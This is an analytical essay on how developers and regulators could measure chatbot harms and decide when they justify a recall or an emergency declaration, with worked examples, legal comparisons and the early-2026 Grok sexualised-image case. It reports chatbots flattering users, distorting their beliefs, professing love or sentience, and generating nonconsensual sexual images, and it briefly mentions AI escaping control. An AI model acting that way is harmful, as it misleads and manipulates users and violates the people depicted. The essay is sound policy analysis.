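The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. The grader found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues consider the second figure a lower bound, since people who later regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

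The severe rate is given to two significant figures, but it is less certain than that. In a check against human graders, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of the human's. But the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "severe" as a match for "moderate", so the model could grade far too many conversations as severe and still do well. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

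They also looked for a trend. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so they used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Nobody has shown that severe cases increased in ordinary conversations, though readers could easily assume so because Gomez and colleagues mention this rise alongside the rate of severe cases.

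The increase might not mean that Claude got worse. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, and 30 (3%) have disempowerment potential. If a better model then eliminates 400 complaints about basic mistakes, the same 30 become 5% of the remaining 600. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. A shift towards riskier topics can't explain the whole increase, because the rates also rose within those topics.

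Complaints would be a poor measure of this harm. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for it more often than to the average conversation, so a CUSUM that counted complaints might never trigger an alarm.

In a newer study, Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and looked for flattery when people asked for personal guidance. Claude flattered users in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.7 flattered users half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. That is good news, but we can't tell from it whether the earlier trend continued, because flattery and disempowerment potential are different measures.

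### From categories to triggers

Gomez and colleagues suggest managing standing conditions by deciding in advance on a tolerance, the level of continuing harm above which somebody has to act. Developers and regulators would first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, and only then set the levels that trigger a response.

The categories matter because changing a definition can alter the reported rate more than any real change does. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, classified 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. They found that 0.21% involved a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90%, 23 times as many, touched on mental health at all. They recommend reporting crises, clinical conversations, and broader emotional or personal conversations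 separately. If OpenAI and Anthropic both used these groups, a regulator could start to compare their figures.

Continuous measurement requires large samples. At a rate of 0.076%, a sample of 1.5 million conversations contains about 1,140 severe cases, and chance alone would typically change that number by about 34. A 10% rise would add about 114 cases, enough to stand out from that variation. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 76 severe cases, and the same rise would add about 8, which is less than the typical chance variation of about 9.

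People can't read that many conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. Software can do most of the counting, but developers will keep improving it, and OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with its past ones. To deal with this, a developer could run the old and new detectors on the same conversations for a month before switching.

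Gomez and colleagues propose three kinds of trigger. The examples here start from OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania, which is 70 per 100,000 weekly users.

| Trigger | Example | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spike | A jump from 70 to 110 in a week | A slow rise |
| Sustained increase | A rise every month for six months | A high level that stays the same |
| Threshold crossing | Any month above 100 | A jump from 20 to 90 |

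None of these numbers comes from a real policy. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a summary of the same research, Gomez and Machado write that somebody still has to define acceptable baselines and decide how large a change should trigger escalation.

### What banks already do

The idea comes from finance. According to Gomez and colleagues, financial firms compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. For instance, a bank that normally loses €1 million a month to card fraud treats that loss as routine but might call an emergency meeting if it reached €1.3 million.

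They also cite the Bank of England, which requires firms to set "impact tolerances", the points at which a disruption becomes intolerable. A bank might decide that its customers can manage without online payments for four hours but not for a day.

These harms resemble fraud more than a payment outage, because fraud never stops, while an outage has a clear beginning. But fraud is much easier to measure, because customers usually notice missing money and call the bank, which can then count the loss in euros. Somebody with a delusion may be very pleased with the chatbot that encouraged it, and so not report it. Banks had to agree on categories of loss before they could monitor losses this way, and Gomez and colleagues think AI developers will have to do the same.

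### When the baseline moves

Gomez and colleagues argue that the useful trigger is an abnormal change in the harm, rather than its presence. This prevents an alarm that never stops, but it can make a bad situation look normal.

Suppose one chatbot has 200 serious cases per 100,000 users every month, and another's rate rises from 20 to 26. An alarm set to go off at a 20% rise would flag the second chatbot but not the first, even though the first has nearly eight times as many cases per user. A developer would benefit from a high first measurement, because cases could then rise by more before the alarm went off.

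A slow rise can also raise the baseline it is measured against. In the series below, the rate stays at 70 for a year and then grows by 2% a month. One alarm goes off if the rate is more than 20% above the average of the previous 12 months. The other goes off if the rate passes a fixed ceiling of 100.

| Month | Cases per 100,000 users | Average of previous 12 months | Rise above average | 20% alarm | Ceiling of 100 |
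|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 0% | Off | Off |
| 12 | 89 | 78 | 13% | Off | Off |
| 24 | 113 | 99 | 13% | Off | On |
| 36 | 143 | 126 | 13% | Off | On |

The rate doubles in three years, but the first alarm never goes off because the average rises too, trailing the rate by only about 13%. The ceiling detects the rise in month 19. The deepfake risk that Abraham and colleagues measured also stayed elevated for 43 months without crossing their alarm line.

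The regulator could instead freeze the baseline at 70, and then the 20% alarm would go off in month 10. But a frozen baseline with a 20% allowance is a ceiling of 84, and that ceiling depends entirely on how much harm there was when somebody first measured it. A trigger for sustained increases would also catch this series if the samples were large enough to distinguish 70 from 71, but it wouldn't catch the chatbot that stays at 200.

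So monitoring needs a fixed ceiling as well as an alarm for change. The third trigger that Gomez and colleagues propose could provide one, as long as nobody raises the threshold whenever the baseline rises. A limit on the total number of cases would also make sense, because if the rate stays at 70 per 100,000 while the number of users doubles from 800 million to 1.6 billion, another 560,000 people a week are affected.

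### Who should set the ceiling

Developers have the data and know the most about how to measure the harm. The Bank of England has good reason to let firms set their own tolerances, since a bank knows its own services and loses business when they fail.

A chatbot developer may have an incentive to allow emotional attachment if it lengthens conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations were about twice as long when chatbots professed love or close friendship, or misrepresented their sentience or abilities. This behaviour may not have caused the extra length, because longer conversations also give a chatbot more chances to behave this way. But a company that benefits from long conversations shouldn't be the one to decide how much emotional attachment is too much.

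A regulator should probably set the ceiling, with advice from clinicians and people who have experienced these harms, and publish its reasons. The regulator has its own incentive to set it high, since a lower ceiling would give it more work. Publishing the reasons would make an overly high ceiling easier to challenge.

The ceiling's effect also depends on what it limits. If it limited the number of users in distress, a developer could meet it by turning those users away, and a chatbot that was unusually good at helping people in a crisis might exceed the limit because more of them used it. Limiting the percentage of replies to people in distress that are bad would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to decide which replies are bad. When OpenAI asked clinicians to do this, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

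If the harm stays above the ceiling, the alarm will again be on all the time. EU air pollution law takes a reasonable approach to this problem: when pollution exceeds a legal limit, the authorities have to draw up a plan to reduce it, but they don't have to declare an emergency every day. A chatbot developer that exceeded a ceiling could similarly get a deadline for reducing the harm and have to publish its progress, with urgent action reserved for sudden increases.

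### The case for ordinary regulation

That solution looks a lot like ordinary regulation, which some people would say is where continuing harms belong. About 20,000 people die on the EU's roads every year. Governments respond with speed limits, driving tests and safety standards for cars, rather than treating each year's deaths as a new emergency. Emergency powers are supposed to end when the emergency does, so a government could use a harm with no end as an excuse to keep them.

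Chatbots are also becoming a normal source of support. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief that calls for regulation, cites a preliminary survey in which about 24% of US adults had used language models for mental health support. A service that so many people use needs permanent rules on testing, advertising and what to do when a user is in danger, which a temporary response team couldn't provide.

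This argument is convincing when a regulator has the authority and the data to act, and the harm is stable enough for the usual procedures to address it in time. If a new rule takes two years, a harm that grows by 2% a month will be about 60% worse when the rule arrives, which is bad but probably manageable. A harm that grows by 20% a month will double about every four months, too fast for ordinary rule-making to keep up.

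The argument also fails if no regulator is responsible for general-purpose chatbots, because the ordinary route then doesn't work in practice. It also doesn't apply to a sudden increase in harm after an update, like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Even if the harm already existed at a lower level, the increase has a start date and the company can reverse it, so people can deal with it as an incident while the slower work on the rest continues.

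## From a statistical alarm to a declared emergency

A rise in complaints can have a harmless cause, and even a real rise in harm rarely justifies emergency powers. So if ministers declared an emergency every time an alarm went off, nearly all the declarations would be mistakes.

Suppose a regulator investigates 500 alarms over ten years, and five of them are real emergencies. Its staff recognise 90% of the real ones but mistake 5% of the others for emergencies. They would correctly recommend four or five declarations and wrongly recommend about 25. A second check with the same accuracy would reduce the wrong recommendations to about one and the correct ones to about four. But the second check has to use different evidence, because two teams reading the same complaints would probably make the same mistakes.

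### What to show beyond an alarm

Before declaring an emergency, a government should be able to show that:

- the harms probably have a common cause
- the harm is continuing, and is growing or likely to grow
- ordinary powers are too slow or too narrow
- the declaration would unlock something that helps

The cause only has to be probable, because proof can take weeks and the harm continues in the meantime. How probable it has to be depends on what the government wants to do. A 60% chance may be plenty for withdrawing an update but far too little for switching off a model that 40 organisations rely on.

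If the harm has already stopped, powers to switch off the model are useless. Money might still help, for example by paying pharmacists to check a month of prescriptions.

Most product defects don't qualify as emergencies because ordinary powers are enough to deal with them. The developer can usually withdraw a faulty update before a government could meet to discuss it, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. If the developer refuses, a regulator may be able to step in. Article 93 of the EU AI Act, for instance, lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

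Some researchers want governments to settle such tests in advance. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government consider setting "triggers" for its emergency plans. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) also calls for pre-defined triggers, subject to democratic accountability. But Wasil and colleagues worked from three scenarios: an AI system that escapes control, the theft of a powerful model, and AI help with biological weapons. A trigger designed for any of these would probably not respond to 120,000 misread dates.

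### Whether emergency laws cover accumulated harm

The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary regulations in an emergency. It defines an emergency to include "an event or situation which threatens serious damage to human welfare". Because this covers situations as well as events, it seems broad enough to include a month of misread dates, or even a continuing harm with no clear beginning.

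The damage also has to be serious and involve something on a list that includes death, illness, homelessness, property damage, and disruption to health services or to supplies of money or food. Late prescriptions and missing benefit payments could qualify. A €50 penalty fee probably doesn't, and €6 million in a month would be hard to call serious damage to a country of nearly 70 million people.

The regulations must also be necessary, urgent and proportionate. They could help a lot with the date errors, because they can temporarily change Acts of Parliament, including those that set benefit deadlines. But the government didn't use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it relied on public health law and a new Act.

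In the United States, the Stafford Act defines an emergency as "any occasion or instance" in which the president determines that states need federal help to save lives, protect property and public health, or avert a catastrophe. The Act's other category, a major disaster, is much narrower. It covers natural catastrophes, and fires, floods and explosions from any cause.

In April 2014 Flint, Michigan, changed its water supply, and lead began to leach from the pipes into people's tap water. President Obama declared an emergency in January 2016 but refused to declare a major disaster, because the contamination was not a natural catastrophe, fire, flood or explosion. So an emergency declaration under the Stafford Act can cover harm that builds up from a common cause over many months.

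A federal emergency declaration would be of limited use against a faulty model. A governor normally has to ask for help and show that the problem is beyond what the state can handle. The declaration then brings federal money, coordination and supplies, such as the bottled water and filters Flint received. A declaration doesn't give the president power to make a private company withdraw an update.

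Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, comes closer to that. It applies when "extraordinary circumstances" lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. On a recommendation from a board of national regulators, the Commission can require a company to assess its part in the threat and take measures of its own choosing to reduce it. The wording doesn't exclude a threat made up of many small harms, though "extraordinary" might rule out a harm that has continued at the same level for years.

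The DSA's crisis mechanism covers only very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It doesn't cover a model that reads dates inside a pharmacy program, however many pharmacies use it, because the model is neither a platform nor a search engine.

None of these laws defines "serious" with a number. Gomez and colleagues warn that officials may be unable to apply such wording under time pressure, and recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand. For example, a government might decide that damage to health services is serious if 10,000 people go without essential medicine for three days. A minister could then spend the first day finding out how many people are affected instead of debating whether the damage is serious.

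Existing plans may also send the problem to the wrong department. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* points out that Australia's closest plan is for cyber incidents, which affect the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. The date errors don't fit that description well, since nobody has broken in and every system is running. The officials in charge would be experts in hacking, with no particular knowledge of pharmacies or benefits.

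### The opioid declaration of 2017

The United States has declared an emergency over many separate cases before. In 2016, about 42,000 people died of opioid overdoses. The deaths occurred in separate incidents across every state and involved prescription painkillers, heroin and fentanyl. The number of deaths had been rising since the 1990s. On 26 October 2017, acting health secretary Eric Hargan declared a nationwide public health emergency.

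Hargan used section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, under which a "disease or disorder" can be an emergency, with no requirement for an outbreak or a starting date. A presidential commission had suggested using either this law or the Stafford Act, but officials argued that the Stafford Act suited disasters limited to one place and time.

The declaration had limited practical effect. The Public Health Emergency Fund contained only about $57,000. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that officials had used three of the 17 powers the declaration made available. They used them to speed up a survey of doctors, some research on treatment, and changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Many of the other powers were designed for infectious diseases or natural disasters. Congress provided billions of dollars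 for treatment and prevention, but through ordinary budget laws.

Opioid deaths dipped slightly in 2018, then rose to about 80,000 in 2021. Fentanyl was spreading and the pandemic disrupted treatment, so the rise doesn't prove the declaration was useless. But a faster survey probably wouldn't have changed the total much.

The declaration is a good precedent for treating scattered cases as one emergency, but it applies poorly to minor harms because each of the 42,000 cases was a death.

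### What China's levels count

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents. In September 2025 a standards committee, TC260, issued a guide for companies that provide generative AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guide has ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. These levels appear to grade one incident at a time. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists criteria that include the importance of the affected services and data and the seriousness of business losses. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, adds social harm in its account of the draft. Neither account describes a rule for adding separate incidents together.

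Companies must report incidents at Level 3 and above immediately, while lower ones go through a routine procedure, according to Digital Policy Alert. A company that graded each misread date separately would presumably report all 120,000 through the routine procedure.

*网络安全事件分级指南*, China's draft guide to grading cybersecurity incidents, puts an incident in the top level if it causes a direct loss of at least 100 million yuan, roughly €12 million, or affects the work and lives of more than 30% of a province's population. If officials treated the faulty update as one incident, the date errors would reach that loss after about 60 days. Under the guide, many small losses from one fault could therefore add up to a top-level incident, but someone would first have to recognise that they had the same cause.

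The date errors might fall under the final reporting rules, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The rules cover incidents caused by software flaws as well as by attacks, according to a translation by China Law Library.

### The decision about the date errors

Suppose an alarm has gone off in the date example, and investigators think there is a 60% chance that the update is to blame. They need 14 days to confirm it. The 4,000 extra errors a day cost €200,000, so the expected cost of waiting is

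0.6 × €200,000 × 14 = €1.68 million

Restoring the old version of the model at all 40 organisations would cost €0.5 million, mostly for testing and undoing changes that relied on the new version. That is less than a third of the expected cost of waiting, so the developer should do it now. It would be worth doing even if there were only an 18% chance that the update had caused the harms.

The case for acting now is even stronger than this comparison suggests, because if the update is causing the harm, the developer will have to pay for the rollback in two weeks anyway. Acting now wastes the €0.5 million only if the update is harmless, which has a 40% chance, so the expected waste is €200,000.

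Switching the model off, by contrast, would cost €20 million a day if each of the 10 million tasks it handles daily costs €2 to do by hand or leave undone. The expected benefit is 60% of €200,000, or €120,000 a day. Even with proof that the update was to blame, the shutdown would cost 100 times as much as the harm it prevented.

If a test were quick enough, the developer could run it before deciding on a full rollback. If restoring the old version at four organisations gave an answer in a day, waiting for it would cost only about €120,000, a reasonable price for avoiding an unnecessary rollback. But if some of the wrong dates might be putting people in hospital, the developer shouldn't delay the rollback to save money.

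This example calls for a recall. The developer should withdraw the update, and the deployers should refund the fees and correct the wrong dates. The sums are large enough for a regulator to check that they do, but none of them needs an emergency declaration for this.

### Numbers that would make it an emergency

More harm does not by itself justify declaring an emergency. Suppose that 40,000 of the 120,000 monthly errors are late prescriptions, about 1,333 a day, and that one in 100 of them kills somebody, which is about 13 deaths a day. If a government values a life at €3 million, the harm is €40 million a day, and even a 60% chance of preventing it would justify a complete shutdown if nothing cheaper worked. But the rollback would still work and still cost €0.5 million, so the developer should do it within hours. Any emergency would then be declared to find the patients who already had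 the wrong date.

| Change to the example | Can a rollback stop the harm? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Recall the update |
| The old version no longer works | No | Stop using the model to read dates |
| One late prescription in 100 is fatal | Yes | Recall within hours, and declare an emergency if pharmacies can't trace the patients in time |
| One in 100 is fatal and the old version no longer works | No | Take pharmacies off the model, and declare an emergency if they can't cope by hand |
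| 500,000 people have missed a benefit payment before the recall | Too late for them | Declare an emergency if benefit offices can't pay them within days |

In the last row, each missed payment might be no worse than before. The government would need to declare an emergency because its usual staff couldn't correct so many missed payments before people ran out of food.

If the harm started at €200,000 a day and doubled every three days, the expected cost of waiting 14 days would be about €11 million, compared with €1.68 million if the harm stayed constant. After about three weeks, the daily harm would reach €33 million, enough for a 60% chance of stopping it to justify the shutdown. A government that expected such growth should start preparing well before the total looked alarming.

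The formula relies on imprecise inputs. The 60% is a judgement, and people who want to act can easily convince themselves that it should be 80%. The €50 is an average, which obscures the harm to benefit claimants. Still, €120,000 and €20 million are so far apart that no plausible change to the 60% would affect the shutdown decision.

### The Grok images

In early 2026, governments had to decide how to respond to a real case with millions of separate harms. On the social network X, users could ask Grok's public account to alter a photo. Interest surged after Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December 2025. Users asked Grok to remove the clothes from photos of women and children, and it posted the results publicly.

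*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted more than 4.4 million Grok images from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters analysed 525,000 of the images with two AI models, one to find women and the other to classify images as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

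The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit group, produced a higher estimate from a random sample of 20,000 images over 11 days. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and scaled this up to a total of 3,002,712, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the average as about 190 a minute, which is 11,400 an hour. Gomez and colleagues give a peak of only 6,700 an hour, so the counts probably used different methods or definitions.

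The sample is large enough that chance has little effect on the 3 million figure, but the CCDH's definition affects it much more. The CCDH included anyone in revealing clothing, such as underwear or swimwear, whether or not the person was real or had agreed, so the figure is not the number of victims.

The CCDH's estimate for children is less precise. Its sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000, with a plausible range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the central estimate rather than the minimum.

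On 8 January, X limited the feature on its platform to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later, it said it would stop Grok's account from making images of real people in revealing clothing. Neither step covered Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

Governments responded with powers they already had.

| Date in 2026 | Government | Action | Power |
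|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India | Gave X 72 hours to report what it had done | Information technology law |
| 10 January | Indonesia | Temporarily blocked Grok | Rules for online services |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Temporarily blocked Grok | Communications law |
| 12 January | UK | Opened an investigation into X | Online Safety Act |
| 14 January | California | Opened an investigation into xAI | State law |
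| 26 January | EU | Opened an investigation into X | DSA |

No government is known to have declared an emergency, though the case for one was strong on most of the tests. The images came from one tool on one platform, and their number had grown about fourteenfold. But governments already had the power to act, and it is hard to think of anything useful a declaration would have added.

The timing also worked against a declaration. The big estimates came out on 22 January, two weeks after the surge had peaked. Anyone deciding on 5 January would have seen many dreadful images but had no reliable total.

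Ordinary powers worked quickly in Indonesia and Malaysia but slowly elsewhere. The investigation by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reached its decision stage only in October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). If X has broken the law, Ofcom can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported in January. A fine might deter other companies, but it comes too late to help women whose pictures spread in the first week.

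Both the UK and the EU have faster options. Ofcom can ask a court for an interim order restricting access to a service, and the Commission can order interim measures under the DSA when users face an urgent risk of serious damage. These powers seem better suited to the Grok images than Article 36, which would have required the Commission to present sexualised images as a threat to public health or public security.

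New rules came later. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December, eleven months after the surge. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules like this or better enforcement of existing ones. The Grok case mostly supports better enforcement, because most of the damage happened in the first few days and a new law could not have taken effect in time.

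The Commission has handled another case of harm that spread just as slowly over many people. It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, and on 3 December 2026 it reached a preliminary view that the company had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to millions of advertisements and billions of views. Two and a half years is a long time for people to keep losing money, but an emergency declaration would have been an odd remedy for a risk that, according to the Commission, remained largely unchanged over four annual reports.

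### The cost of a false alarm

A faulty product can still do a lot of good, which people who worry about missing an emergency can easily forget. The model in the date example makes 5,000 errors a day but completes 9,995,000 tasks correctly, and a shutdown would stop those too. If staff did the work by hand and made one mistake in every 1,000 tasks, they would make 10,000 errors a day, twice as many as the faulty model.

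In October 1995, a UK government committee warned that some newer contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of a blood clot. The warning was based on good evidence, but the risk rose only from about 15 to 25 cases a year per 100,000 women. About 1.5 million women were taking the pills, so switching all of them to older ones might have prevented about 150 clots a year. Instead of switching, many women stopped taking the pill, although pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than any of the pills did. Researchers later linked the scare to about 13,000 extra abortions in England and Wales the following year.

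The committee had advised women not to stop without seeing a doctor. But a warning about a widely used product can cause harm when people overreact to it, and a government announcing an emergency over an AI model would face the same problem. Some patients might distrust every prescription from a pharmacy that used the model, including those with the right date.

Users can also miss a model that has a replacement. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but brought it back for paying users within days because so many complained. Some had grown attached to GPT-4o. A regulator might think that kind of attachment unhealthy and still want to avoid cutting off access overnight.

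A false alarm also weakens the next warning. Suppose that after one unnecessary recall, four of the 40 organisations ignore the next one. If it concerns a fault like the date errors, those four will keep making 400 extra errors a day, at a daily cost of €20,000, until they change their minds. The number four is a guess, because nobody has measured this effect for AI recalls. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing public explanations in advance that avoid panic and misattribution. These would help only if the government were also willing to say how uncertain it was.

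The harm from a missed event is harder to see. Nobody in Flint could point to a single day when the disaster happened, and people kept drinking the water for more than a year. Officials get blamed for declaring a false emergency, but they can usually excuse waiting too long by saying that the evidence was unclear. This incentive to wait is a reason to make the less disruptive responses easy to use before anyone is certain.

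### Responding in stages

Governments and companies usually have options between doing nothing and declaring an emergency. Open Forum lists several, including restricting access to a model, changing its settings, pausing it, rolling it back, and isolating affected systems. For the date errors, the steps might look like this.

| Step | What happens | Who decides | When to take it |
|---|---|---|---|
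| Check | Staff compare a sample of dates with the original forms | Deployers | An alarm goes off |
| Limit | Staff confirm every date written only in numbers | Deployers, on the developer's advice | The sample contains too many errors |
| Recall | The developer restores the old version | Developer, or a regulator if it refuses | The update is a plausible cause |
| Suspend | The most dangerous uses stop | Sector regulators | A recall fails or takes too long |
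| Declare | The government suspends benefit deadlines and pays for extra staff | Ministers | Ordinary services can't cope |

The steps don't have to happen in this order. If late prescriptions were killing people, a pharmacy regulator should suspend pharmacies' use of the model at once and let the banks keep using it.

Narrow measures have worked before while letting most uses continue. Zhang and colleagues give two examples. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini model from making images of people after some of them turned out badly, but left the rest of the service running. Chinese regulators restricted OpenClaw, an AI agent that could delete users' emails by mistake, at state-owned companies and government agencies.

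A narrow measure can leave a gap. X's restrictions, for example, didn't cover Grok's app. A rollback may bring back security holes that the update fixed. Open Forum therefore recommends that governments work out beforehand who can authorise each measure and how it would affect essential services. For example, a pharmacy that has let go of the staff who used to read its forms can't go back to reading them by hand at a day's notice.

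### Ending an emergency

Emergency powers need an end date, especially for harms that never reach zero. UK emergency regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and after seven days if Parliament doesn't approve them. Measures under Article 36 of the DSA can last three months and be extended for up to three more. The US opioid declaration expires after 90 days unless the health secretary renews it, and health secretaries were still renewing it in March 2025, more than seven years after the first declaration.

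An end date makes ministers explain themselves again, but it doesn't tell them whether to stop. For the date errors, a government could end the emergency when:

- checks of the model's output have found no more than about 1,000 errors a day for two weeks
- staff have corrected the wrong dates that could still hurt somebody
- the usual offices can deal with the remaining cases

The checks should use the original forms instead of complaints. Complaints may continue for months after the fault is gone, as people discover old mistakes, or stop early because people have given up on the helpline.

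A company's promise of safeguards is not enough reason to lift a block on its model. Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X had promised or introduced safeguards. Yet The News International cites a Reuters report that Grok was still making sexualised images on request, even when users said that the people in them had not consented. A regulator could have spent an afternoon trying the same requests itself before lifting a block.

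The developer should also release the repaired update to a few organisations first, so that the others can keep using the old version if the repair fails.
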